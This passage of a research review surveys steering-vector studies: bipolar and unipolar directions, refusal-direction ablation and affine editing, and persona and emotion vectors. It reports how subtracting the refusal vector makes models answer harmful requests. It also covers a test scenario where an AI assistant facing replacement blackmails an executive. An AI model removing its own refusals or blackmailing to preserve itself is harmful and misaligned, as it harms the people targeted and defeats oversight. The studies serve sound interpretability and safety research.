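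That later paper, *The Geometry Of Conceptors*, compares the two kinds of vector directly, using activations instead of generated text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote sentences on 24 topics each for sentiment, political stance and depression. Each topic had a version for each pole and at least two neutral or ordinary versions. They made vectors from some topics, moved the activations of sentences on other topics by equal distances along each vector, and scored the results with a linear readout trained to separate the poles.

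On average, adding the bipolar vector shifted the score by 0.294 towards the positive pole, and adding the unipolar one shifted it by 0.055. Because the readout is linear, subtracting a vector must shift the score by the same amount in the opposite direction, so this test cannot detect any asymmetry between the signs. Subtracting the unipolar vector therefore moves activations only about a fifth as far towards the opposite pole as subtracting the bipolar one. The comparison somewhat favours the bipolar vector, since the readout was trained on the same contrast.

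The unipolar vector had the wrong sign in one case, political stance in Qwen-2.5-3B. Adding the "left minus neutral" vector moved the score to the right, by 0.018 with one kind of neutral sentence and 0.016 with the other, so subtracting it would have made the activations look more left-wing. The shifts are small, but they show that a vector made entirely from left-wing and neutral sentences does not always point from right to left.

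### Three comparisons for depression

Depression can plausibly be compared with several things, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried three. They don't assume that flourishing is the psychological opposite of depression. The first results column below gives the shift in a score that runs from flourishing to depression. The second gives how well a vector made from some symptoms matches the same contrast for other symptoms, measured as the share of that contrast's squared length that lies along the vector. Both are averages over the five models.

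| Comparison with "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal" | Shift in score | Match on other symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing: hobbies bring excitement and delight | 0.22 | 24% |
| Ordinary functioning: hobbies are as interesting as before | 0.09 | 32% |
| Explicit absence: hobbies "have not lost their ordinary appeal" | 0.03 | 67% |

The explicit-absence vector is the most consistent across symptoms but the least related to flourishing. This may be because sentences denying a symptom resemble one another, whatever the symptom. The vector may then partly encode the difference between a plain statement and one containing "not", so subtracting it might add negation rather than happiness.

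By contrast, the reverse of a bipolar vector points towards the intended kind of text, but perhaps only on the topics used to make the vector. A left-minus-right vector made from some policy topics accounted for between 2% and 33% of the left–right difference on other topics, depending on the model. Vectors comparing left-wing sentences with neutral descriptions accounted for 57% to 65% of the left–neutral difference on other topics, perhaps because the neutral sentences all followed the formula "different proposals are being discussed by the public". So subtracting a left-minus-right vector built from sentences about health insurance may not produce right-wing views on immigration.

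The same data give some indication of whether real means lie on a line with neutral between the poles. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues drew a line from the neutral mean to the midpoint between the two poles and marked its halfway point. In 119 of 120 fits, both poles fell on the far side of that point from neutral. If neutral had been on the line between the poles, the poles would have fallen on opposite sides of that point. The planar example above has the same arrangement as the 119 fits. In these data, then, both poles differ from neutral in a shared way, and the reversed unipolar vector removes some of what they share. The stock phrases in the neutral sentences may account for part of this shared difference.

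### Where the information about the opposite comes from

A vector connects two means, but other methods represent a concept with several directions at once. A conceptor, for example, is a filter that largely keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrinks the rest. Researchers can fit a conceptor to positive examples alone or to both poles together.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took the ten strongest directions from fits to both poles and to each pole alone, and measured how much of the bipolar sentiment vector they captured. In two Gemma models, the directions from both poles captured at least 95% of the vector's squared length, while those from either pole alone captured about 10%. The gap was smaller for political leaning and in Qwen.

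The later paper gives a formula that explains why pooling helps. If the two poles have equal numbers of examples, the spread of the pooled activations around their overall mean is

R = R_within + ¼ δδᵀ,

where R_within is the average spread inside each pole and δ is the bipolar vector. The second term adds variation along the line between the poles. Positive examples measured from their own mean have only the variation among themselves, such as differences in topic and wording, and this need not point towards the negative examples.

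Methods other than pooling can also supply this information. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison in five models, using twenty directions and a contrast from a group of texts left out of the fit. They first subtracted each set's own mean, then a centre shared by both poles. The percentages below show how much of the left-out sentiment contrast each fit captured in Gemma-2-2B-IT.

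| Examples used for the fit | Own mean subtracted | Shared centre subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Both poles | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| Positive only | 52.3% | 78.1% |
| Negative only | 48.4% | 80.2% |

When each set was centred on its own mean, the pooled fit beat the positive-only fit in all fifteen combinations of model and data, and the negative-only fit in fourteen. With a shared centre, it beat the positive-only fit in only four and the negative-only fit in six.

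The shared centre lies halfway between the two poles, so positive examples measured from it are all displaced by about half the bipolar vector. A fit to those examples alone still captures the direction to the negative pole, because negative examples helped determine the centre. The opposite concept has to enter the calculation through either the examples or the reference point. This doesn't directly explain the earlier 10% figure, since the formula in that paper subtracts no mean and the test used the same sentences as the fit.

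### Strengthening both poles without a minus sign

Once a method has a suitable reference point, it can push positive texts one way and negative texts the other without anyone choosing a sign. A conceptor can do this with

h′ = h + tC(h − c),

where C is the conceptor, c is the midpoint of the examples used to fit it, and t sets the strength. For a bipolar fit, h − c tends to point in opposite directions for positive and negative texts, so the same formula can make the first more positive and the second more negative. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to both.

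Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this with the linear readout described above, in 30 conditions that combined five models, three concepts and two neutral references. Conceptors with twenty directions, fitted to examples of both poles, strengthened both poles on average in all 30 conditions. Conceptors fitted to positive and neutral examples did so in seven of them. For the bipolar fits, the neutral reference affected only the size of the step, so their 30 conditions amount to fifteen separate tests. The gains were also small, about 0.03 on the readout's scale.

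A single direction can also strengthen both poles. Stretching activations away from the midpoint along the bipolar vector did so on average in every condition, with larger gains of 0.13 to 0.15. It was less reliable on individual groups of held-out topics, strengthening both poles in 38 of 60 cases, compared with 56 for the conceptors. Stretching along a line from neutral to the midpoint of the two poles worked in none of the 30 conditions, even though the line was fitted using examples of both. Negative examples therefore help only if the fit contrasts them with the positive ones.

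The effect carried over to generated text for the bipolar conceptors. A language-model judge found that text steered with them expressed the input's own pole more strongly than unsteered text in 47% to 50% of comparisons. The figure was 13% for adding the bipolar vector and 74% for asking the model to express that pole more strongly. This test did not include unipolar conceptors, so the evidence that bipolar fitting works better comes only from the activation scores.

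## What does subtracting the refusal vector do?

Subtracting the refusal vector makes chat models answer most of the harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The reversed vector could represent "comply", "this request is harmless" or merely "do not refuse". This effect doesn't show which, because any of the three would lead a model to answer.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computes the refusal vector for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The vector is a model's mean activation on 128 harmful requests minus its mean on 128 harmless ones, taken over the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. The reversed vector therefore points from harmful requests towards harmless ones. But the models also refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so the vector mixes harm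 with refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" names the refusal direction for its effect on the model. The paper computes a candidate vector for each layer and token position, then selects the one that best induces refusal when added and prevents it when ablated, while changing little else. The effect of subtracting the vector was not one of the selection criteria.

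### Adding, subtracting and ablating

Adding the vector makes the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical.

Arditi and colleagues tried to prevent refusal both by ablating the vector at every layer and by subtracting it at one layer. The table gives the results for Llama-3 8B. The loss in the last row measures how poorly the steered model predicts the replies the unsteered model gave to harmless requests.

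| Measure | Unsteered | Ablation | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a stock refusal phrase | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Replies to harmful requests judged safe | 97% | 15% | 16% |
| Loss on ordinary replies to harmless requests | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |

In all 13 models, subtraction and ablation removed refusal equally well, but subtraction disturbed the harmless replies far more. Subtraction raised the loss to between two and four times its normal value, while ablation raised it by at most 36%. A higher loss shows that the model had become less likely to write what it normally writes, but doesn't prove that the text was garbled.

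Arditi and colleagues attribute the difference to where the activations start. Subtracting the vector moves a harmful request's activations to about where those of harmless requests normally lie. It moves a harmless request's activations equally far, into a region that ordinary text doesn't reach. Ablation moves both kinds to the same position along the vector, which in these models was close to that of harmless requests.

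### Measuring refusal from a reference point

Ablation worked in those models because zero happened to be a reasonable value for the component along the vector. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that zero may not mean "no refusal". Zero also wasn't the boundary between the probe's two groups at 4 and 6. Their alternative, affine concept editing (ACE), measures refusal relative to the average activation on requests that the model answers.

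Let μ₀ be that average, let μ₁ be the average on requests that the model refuses, and let r = μ₁ − μ₀ be the refusal vector. To apply ACE to an activation h, we first take its difference from the reference point, h − μ₀. We then split this difference into a part along r and a remainder q at right angles to r:

h = μ₀ + q + ar, where a = (h − μ₀)·r / |r|².

The number a is the amount of refusal in h. It is 0 at μ₀ and 1 at μ₁. Like a probe's score, it includes a constant, which is what "affine" means here. The constant comes from the reference point.

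The last step replaces a with a chosen amount α and leaves q alone:

h′ = μ₀ + q + αr.

If P(x) is the part of a vector x that lies along r, we can write the same result as

h′ = h − P(h) + P(μ₀) + αr.

The first two terms on the right are ordinary ablation. The third restores the component along r that non-refusing activations normally have, and the fourth adds the desired amount of refusal.

Ablation leaves out the last two terms, so it gives the same result as ACE with α = −k, where k = μ₀·r / |r|². It overshoots "no refusal" if k is positive and leaves some refusal in place if k is negative. It lands exactly on the non-refusing average only when k is zero.

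Suppose r has length 4 in two models. In model A, the average component along r is 1 for harmless requests and 5 for harmful ones, so k is 0.25. In model B, the averages are 20 and 24, so k is 5. The table shows the average amount of refusal, a, after each operation.

| Operation | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Subtracting r | −1 | 0 |
| Ablation in model A | −0.25 | −0.25 |
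| Ablation in model B | −5 | −5 |
| ACE with α = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation does little harm in model A, but in model B it pushes every activation past "no refusal" by five times the normal distance between refusing and not refusing. Subtraction has the same effect in both models because it doesn't depend on where zero is, but it overshoots for harmless requests.

Something like model B may exist. Marshall and colleagues ablated the refusal vector in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, and the model produced strings of digits and word fragments. ACE with α = 0 gave fluent text for the same prompt. The activations showed that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. The paper prints only one prompt for this comparison, so this shows that ablation can fail but not how often.

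Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open models and used Llama 3 70B to classify whether each reply was a refusal. They wanted a given α to produce the same behaviour whatever the request. Adding a multiple of r cannot do this, because with a coefficient of 0 the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. ACE made refusal behaviour on the two kinds of request more similar, although in some models no steering method fully controlled refusal.

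In Llama 3 8B, control was nearly perfect at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 rather than at 0 and 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the vector may be imperfect, or that replacing one component doesn't erase all the information about refusal. The slightly negative value is therefore better understood as a margin for error than as the opposite of refusal, because it more reliably produced the ordinary answers that α = 0 was meant to produce.

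ACE also changes what it means to reverse a concept. Marshall and colleagues note that they could have treated non-refusal as the behaviour and refusal as its absence. The vector would then be −r, the reference point would be μ₁, and an amount α of refusal would become 1 − α of non-refusal. Full non-refusal therefore corresponds to α = 0 on the original scale, not α = −1. Reversing the concept this way is the steering equivalent of flipping the signs of both a probe's weights and its offset.

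### Why both signs work

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested both adding and subtracting the refusal vector on three newer models and traced how the effect spreads through later layers.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, unsteered → vector added | Harmful requests given unsafe answers, unsteered → vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% → 100% | 0% → 80% |
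| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% → 97% | 2% → 85% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.5% → 98.5% | 4% → 83% |

The columns use different measures, so the smaller effect of subtraction isn't good evidence of an asymmetry. A response to a harmless request counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, while an answer to a harmful request counted as unsafe only if a separate model judged it so.

The vector works mainly through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. A head computes attention scores, which determine how much it draws from each earlier token, and then copies a transformed version of the information there. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the scores at their unsteered values, the steering effect fell by only 8.8 percentage points on average. Freezing the information that the heads copied reduced it by 64 points.

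This helps explain why subtraction roughly reverses the effect of addition. The vector's direct contribution to a head's output is the vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, then scaled by a positive number that depends on the text. Reversing the vector's sign therefore reverses this contribution, though its size may change. If the vector worked mainly by changing the attention scores, reversing its sign would not simply reverse its effect, because those scores pass through a nonlinear function.

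The symmetry is incomplete because the vector also acts through the MLPs, the nonlinear parts of each layer that process one token at a time. When Cheng and colleagues removed the vector's direct effect on the MLPs, addition weakened by 50 points and subtraction by 76 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Qwen 3 8B, addition weakened more, by 60 points compared with 33 for subtraction.

The components can also oppose one another, as in Gemma 2 2B, where one head worked against the steering. Cheng and colleagues translated this head's contribution into vocabulary words and found nothing coherent, but the reversed contribution gave words related to harm. Adding the refusal vector therefore seems to make this head remove the concept that other heads are adding. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may happen because the model stores several features in overlapping directions.

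### Not refusing is not always complying

A model that has stopped refusing may still not do what the user wants. After ablating Llama-3 70B's refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues asked it for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It said it was happy to help, then explained why the Earth is round. A test that looks for refusal phrases would count this as a successful ablation, though the model didn't comply.

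The figures for Llama-3 8B support the same conclusion. With ablation, only 1% of the replies to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase, but 15% were judged safe. So at least 14% were judged safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. The judge may have misclassified some of these, but the reversed direction doesn't guarantee full compliance.

Ablation may also weaken other kinds of pushback. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1 to 6 points in all 13 models. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the ordinary Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated version offered possible reasons for the secrecy. Arditi and colleagues find such differences understandable because the test covers topics close to those models refuse, including conspiracies and stereotypes.

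### Does the reverse mean "harmless"?

Steering could make a model answer a harmful request either by making it represent the request as harmless, or by suppressing the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

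Zhao and colleagues examined harmless requests that the models refuse and harmful requests that they answer. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness vector at the first position and a refusal vector at the second. In Llama 2, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

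Adding either vector can cause refusal, so refusal alone doesn't show what each vector represents. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Recognising harm should then lead to "Certainly", the more agreeable answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2, and the other models' results were similar.

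| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Harmfulness added | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal added | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | Refusal subtracted | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness subtracted | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal subtracted | Stays "Certainly" |

Subtracting the harmfulness vector made the model classify harmful requests as harmless, but subtracting the refusal vector did not. When the requests were harmless, subtracting the refusal vector even pushed the model towards answering "Yes" when asked whether they could cause harm. If the reversed refusal vector meant "this request is harmless", the answer should have stayed "No". The meaning "say yes" fits this result much better, at least in a task where the model chooses between two words.

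Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, then asked the model which of several requests it should accept or reject. Its answers tended to match its behaviour before the ablation, although its explanations were incoherent. This suggests that the ablation changed what the model did with harmful requests more than how it classified them.

Other evidence connects the refusal vector more closely to harm. Arditi and colleagues compared the vectors from four chat models with activations in the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The activations still aligned strongly with the vectors for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. The direction must therefore carry information other than refusal in the base models, and harmfulness is an obvious candidate. Cheng and colleagues also found that the vector's contributions to attention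 heads corresponded to words for both refusal and harm, such as "forbidding", "safety" and "malignant".

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the vectors come from different comparisons. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, as did Cheng and colleagues, so their vectors could easily include information about harm. Zhao and colleagues compared refused requests with accepted ones for their refusal vector, and took harmfulness from a different token. Reversing the first kind of vector may reduce both harm and refusal, while reversing the second seems mainly to favour agreement.

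### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also decline questions that are ambiguous or that they cannot answer. If the reversed refusal vector meant only "harmless", subtracting the refusal vector should have little effect on how models respond to these questions. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate vectors for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm, mainly in Qwen3-4B.

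Each vector came from 64 pairs of questions, and both questions in a pair followed the same template. For ambiguity, one pair compared "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" with a version that specified the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, one pair compared a question about who wrote an invented novel with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Each vector pointed from the questions the model should answer to the ones it should decline.

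At some layers, mostly in the middle of the model, subtracting each vector made the model decline fewer of the corresponding questions. Random vectors had no such effect. Steering with one vector also affected the other two kinds of question, and the vectors' cosine similarities confirmed that they partly share a direction. Subtracting the harm vector therefore probably makes the model favour answering over declining in general, rather than only marking a request as harmless. This can be unhelpful, since a model that answers the question about the invented novel may make up an author.

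The choice of comparison questions mattered here too. Itai and colleagues also made vectors from separately collected sets of questions, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal, and these had weaker effects in both directions than the vectors from matched pairs. Separately collected sets may also differ in style and subject, and the vector and its reverse then capture those differences.

There may not be a single refusal vector to reverse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed geometrically. Those for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals based on a model's limited abilities or an underspecified request. Yet steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing when appropriate and refusing too often.

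To explain this, the paper used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a small number of active units called latents. It found that the different kinds of refusal share a core of latents, and that each kind also has its own latents, which shaped how the model worded its refusal. So subtracting any of the vectors can reduce refusal in general by acting on the shared core. But ablating a single direction left other components of refusal in place.

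## What does subtracting a persona or emotion vector do?

Subtracting a persona vector, a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy, usually weakens the trait, though less reliably than adding the vector strengthens it. It is harder to tell whether subtraction also produces the opposite trait, because many experiments measure only how much of the original trait is left. Experiments that also record how much money a model gives away, or who it claims to be, have found traces of an opposite in some cases and quite different behaviour in others.

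### How researchers make persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and applied it to traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The researchers start with a plain-language description of the trait. They then write instructions that elicit the trait, instructions that suppress it, and questions that should get different answers under the two sets of instructions. A second model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit their instructions. The persona vector is the difference-of-means vector for the remaining answers.

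The suppressing instructions may only elicit the model's ordinary behaviour, even though this looks like a contrast between opposites. If so, the reversed evil vector would point towards ordinary answers rather than saintly ones.

Sun and Zhang (2026) note in *Persona Vectors in Games* that Chen and colleagues found steering towards a trait generally works better than steering away from it. Chen and colleagues also subtracted persona vectors from models that fine-tuning had made more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. This lowered the trait scores, but strong subtraction also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

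### Floors and ceilings

A low score for evil doesn't show that a model has become good. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tests for evil with questions such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash. Suppose two models have been steered away from evil. One replies, "Take it back to them tonight," and the other replies, "Wallets are usually made of leather." Both replies should score about 0 for evil, although only the first is kind.

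Most chat models would advise returning the wallet, which also scores about 0. Subtracting the evil vector cannot lower that score, whatever it does to the activations. This floor effect can make a vector that works in both directions look as if it works in only one. Testing subtraction on models that already show the trait, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

Scores also have a ceiling. Zeng and colleagues made persona vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and added each with coefficients up to 2.5. They call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points at the largest coefficient. The gains below are averages over the traits in each group.

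| Group of traits | Natural traits, Qwen / gpt-oss | Average gain, Qwen | Average gain, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General style and character | 3 of 19 / 7 of 18 | 21.4 | 11.3 |
| Behaviour as a clinician | 6 of 17 / 6 of 17 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Behaviour as a primary-school teacher | 6 of 8 / 7 of 8 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Behaviour as an autonomous agent | 9 of 9 / 9 of 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The traits that gained most were ones the models don't normally show, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues therefore see persona vectors as a map of what training has made habitual, left dormant or suppressed, rather than as sliders that turn any trait up or down. Part of this pattern is due to the 100-point cap on scores, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. A small gain is stronger evidence for their view when the trait starts at 75 and has room to gain 25.

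The same ceiling leaves natural traits plenty of room to fall, so they are good for testing subtraction. Examples include empathy and trustworthiness in a clinician, patience in a teacher and ethical conduct in an agent. A model with its empathy vector subtracted might become matter-of-fact, or it might become cruel. We would learn more from either result than from subtracting evil from a model that isn't evil. Zeng and colleagues did not run this test, and they list a systematic trial of negative coefficients among the controls their study lacks. Their evidence against the slider therefore comes only from adding the vectors.

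Adding a trait's vector can also affect a model that shows none of the trait without steering. Zeng and colleagues could not make an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write any evil answers. They took one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to have fewer scruples, and added it to the original model. The average evil score rose as high as 62, although individual answers varied widely and the model's reasoning sometimes led it to refuse. A score of 0 without steering is therefore weak evidence about what adding a vector can do, and the effect of adding a vector doesn't show what subtracting it would do.

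### Altruism and selfishness

The amount of money a model gives away measures its altruism more directly than a trait score does. Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be either altruistic or self-interested, and made an altruism vector from its answers. They then steered the model with this vector while it played six economic games. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say.

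Without steering, the model gave away $15 on average. With a coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55. Subtracting the vector made its choices slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2. Since the model could give at most $15 less than usual but $85 more, we should expect subtraction to have the smaller effect.

The floor doesn't explain why the amounts rose again below −2 in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, so a selfish player might offer more to avoid a rejection. A selfish player has no such reason in the dictator game. If the reversed vector simply meant "selfish", the model should have given less and less until it gave nothing.

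Yet the model's explanations did become more selfish. The table shows how often certain words appeared per response.

| Word | Coefficient −3 | No steering | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" (dictator game) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "payoff" (game about compensating someone for a loss) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The drop in "kind" from 0.02 to 0 means little because the word was already rare. The increase in "utility" is better evidence that subtraction produces an opposite. A model could stop being altruistic without talking about utility, so subtraction seems to have added a calculating kind of self-interest. This language likely comes from the self-interested instructions used to make the vector.

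Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not lie on a single line. They had found that the model scored about the same for altruism with selfish instructions as with none, and that its activations had similar components along the vector in both cases. The model may be fairly selfish by default, or the vector may not capture selfishness well. Strong steering may also have begun to disrupt the model, which could explain the larger donations. With large coefficients of either sign, the model's choices sometimes didn't match its stated reasons.

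A forgiveness vector produced even less consistent results. Subtracting it hardly changed the forgiveness ratings in games about choosing a partner, but changed them a lot in games about trusting someone after a betrayal. In some versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, subtracting it made the model sound more forgiving.

Ratings could also mislead when Sun and Zhang added the vector. In the trust games, larger coefficients made the model talk more about "rebuilding confidence", which the judge rated as very forgiving, but the model entrusted less money to the other player, often around $30. With a negative coefficient, a judge that mostly responds to wording could similarly mistake harsher language for harsher conduct.

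### Subtracting a personality from the weights

Researchers can also subtract a trait from a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that stay the same from one text to the next. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two for each of the "Big Five" personality traits used in psychology. One copy was trained on dialogues by characters high in the trait, and the other on dialogues by characters low in it. A personality vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the original model's.

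To test whether subtraction produces the opposite personality, they subtracted each vector once from the original weights. The resulting models answered a personality questionnaire in interview form, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The last column shows the scores of models fine-tuned directly to be low in the trait.

| Trait | Original | "High" vector subtracted | "Low" vector subtracted | Fine-tuned to be low |
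|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 | 2.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 | 2.02 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 | 1.33 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 | 2.20 |

Subtracting a "high" vector lowered the score for every trait, as expected. Subtracting a "low" vector also left all five scores below the original model's, although Sun and colleagues, who report these scores, write that it raised them. Every score was still higher after subtracting the "low" vector than after subtracting the corresponding "high" vector, so the vectors carry some information that distinguishes the two ends of a trait.

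On average, subtracting the "high" vectors lowered scores by 1.44 points and subtracting the "low" vectors lowered them by 0.55. If the effects add up, both subtractions cause a general drop of about 1 point, and a trait-specific effect of about 0.45 points increases the drop for the "high" vectors and reduces it for the "low" ones. The general drop is more than twice as large as the trait-specific effect, which is the part that behaves like a reversal.

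The drop may come from disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which the models produced after subtraction even though the prompt for these tests told them to imagine being a real person. Such an answer would probably score low for any trait, because 1 on the scoring scale meant "not at all".

Subtracting the "high" neuroticism vector gave a neuroticism score of 1.30, well below the 2.20 of the model fine-tuned to be low in neuroticism. A person low in neuroticism stays calm under stress, but a model can also score low by denying that it has feelings, so the score doesn't show that subtraction made the model exceptionally calm. Although the scale has a neutral midpoint of 3, even its lowest score doesn't distinguish the opposite of a trait from its absence.

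Sun and colleagues explain the disclaimers by what the vectors have in common. All ten had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, whereas vectors for opposite traits would have negative similarities if they encoded only the traits. Every model had also learned to chat like a person with feelings and opinions. If s is this shared part and d is the part specific to a trait, then roughly

high vector = s + d

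low vector = s − d.

Subtracting the high vector gives −s − d, and subtracting the low vector gives −s + d, so both remove the conversational style s as well as changing the trait d. These vectors are unipolar, meaning that each compares a fine-tuned model with the original model. The low vector minus the high one is a bipolar comparison between the two fine-tuned models. It equals −2d because the shared style cancels out, so it should reverse the trait with less damage to the conversation.

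For a disagreeable model, adding the "low" vector also works better than subtracting the "high" one. Fine-tuning for low agreeableness lowered the score to 1.33, compared with 2.60 for subtraction. The "low" vector came from examples of disagreeable people. When it was added at double strength, the model called the listener "just a pawn in my game", which is actively disagreeable rather than just less agreeable.

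### Calm, desperation and blackmail

Emotions have more plausible opposites than most personality traits, but the right opposite isn't always obvious. *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction?*, an informal test on a small early model, makes a fear vector by comparing dangerous situations with safe ones. In one pair of prompts, someone is at the edge of a rooftop in the first and at the edge of a meadow in the second. The reverse of this vector points towards safety rather than courage, which is another possible opposite of fear.

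In the largest study of such vectors, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the vectors in a fictional scenario where an AI email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases, according to The Decoder, though IT Brief New Zealand notes that this was an earlier, unreleased version. Adding a "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and adding a "calm" vector reduced it.

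These results show that calm and desperation have opposite effects on blackmail in this scenario, but not that one vector is the reverse of the other, since two unrelated changes could also push blackmail in opposite directions. Adding anger had a less regular effect. *Does GPT-2 Have a Fear Direction?* reports that with strong enough steering, the model's behaviour changed into something qualitatively different from anger. If steering more strongly with the same emotion can change the kind of behaviour, a test with one negative coefficient is a poor guide to the effects of others.

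*Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, subtracted the calm vector. It follows Anthropic's method, which starts from stories that convey an emotion without naming it. The emotion's vector is the mean activation on its stories minus the mean over all 171 emotions. A further step removes variation also found in emotionless dialogue. The negated calm vector therefore points from calm towards the average of the other 170 emotions, which has no obvious name.

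| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Calm subtracted | 91% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Calm added | 82% |

The rates are in the order one would expect if subtracting calm made the model agitated, but the evidence is weak. *Gemotions* ran 100 trials per condition, so the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is about 5 points. Even the 9-point gap between adding and subtracting calm could plausibly be due to chance. The baseline of 86% also leaves room for an increase of only 14 points.

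*Gemotions* attributes the higher blackmail rates to "adding agitation", but the experiment measured only blackmail. Subtracting calm might instead make a model spiteful, and a spiteful model might well choose blackmail too. On the second-largest axis of variation in the paper's map of emotions, those close to calm, such as "serene" and "peaceful", lie at the opposite end from "stubborn", "vindictive" and "spiteful". Checking the model's messages for signs of agitation and spite would help settle which explanation is right.

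No two emotion vectors in the map are exactly opposed. Near-synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" have cosine similarities of about 0.95, but the most opposed pair, "disturbed" and "smug", only reaches −0.80. "Happy" and "sad" are not among the ten most opposed pairs. Negating the "disturbed" vector therefore gives a direction closer to "smug" than to any other emotion on the list.

A bipolar vector had a clearer effect in *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, another informal experiment, which used the smaller Gemma 3 12B. Its author wrote 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing one situation in desperate and calm terms, and used them to make a desperate-minus-calm vector. The second results column gives the share of outputs that still made sense.

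| Steering coefficient | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (towards calm) | 0% | 73% |
| −1 (towards calm) | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| +1 (towards desperation) | 80% | 80% |
| +2 (towards desperation) | 0% | 7% |

At a coefficient of −1, blackmail fell from 67% to 13% while every output remained coherent. The experiment used only 15 to 20 runs per condition, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise to 80% amounts to only two or three extra cases, so the evidence for an effect in that direction is much weaker. The rate was 0% at +2 because nearly all the outputs were nonsense.

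As a partial check, the author tested four random vectors. At a magnitude of 2, all four made every output incoherent, whereas subtracting the emotion vector left most outputs intact. The author did not make this comparison at a magnitude of 1, which produced the most interesting result. The author is about 80% confident that the steering effect is real, but only about 50% confident that emotion explains it.

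As with *Love − Hate*, subtracting this vector should move the model towards the other pole, which here is calm. The drop in blackmail is consistent with that, but also with the model merely no longer being desperate. The experiment did not rate how calm the outputs were.

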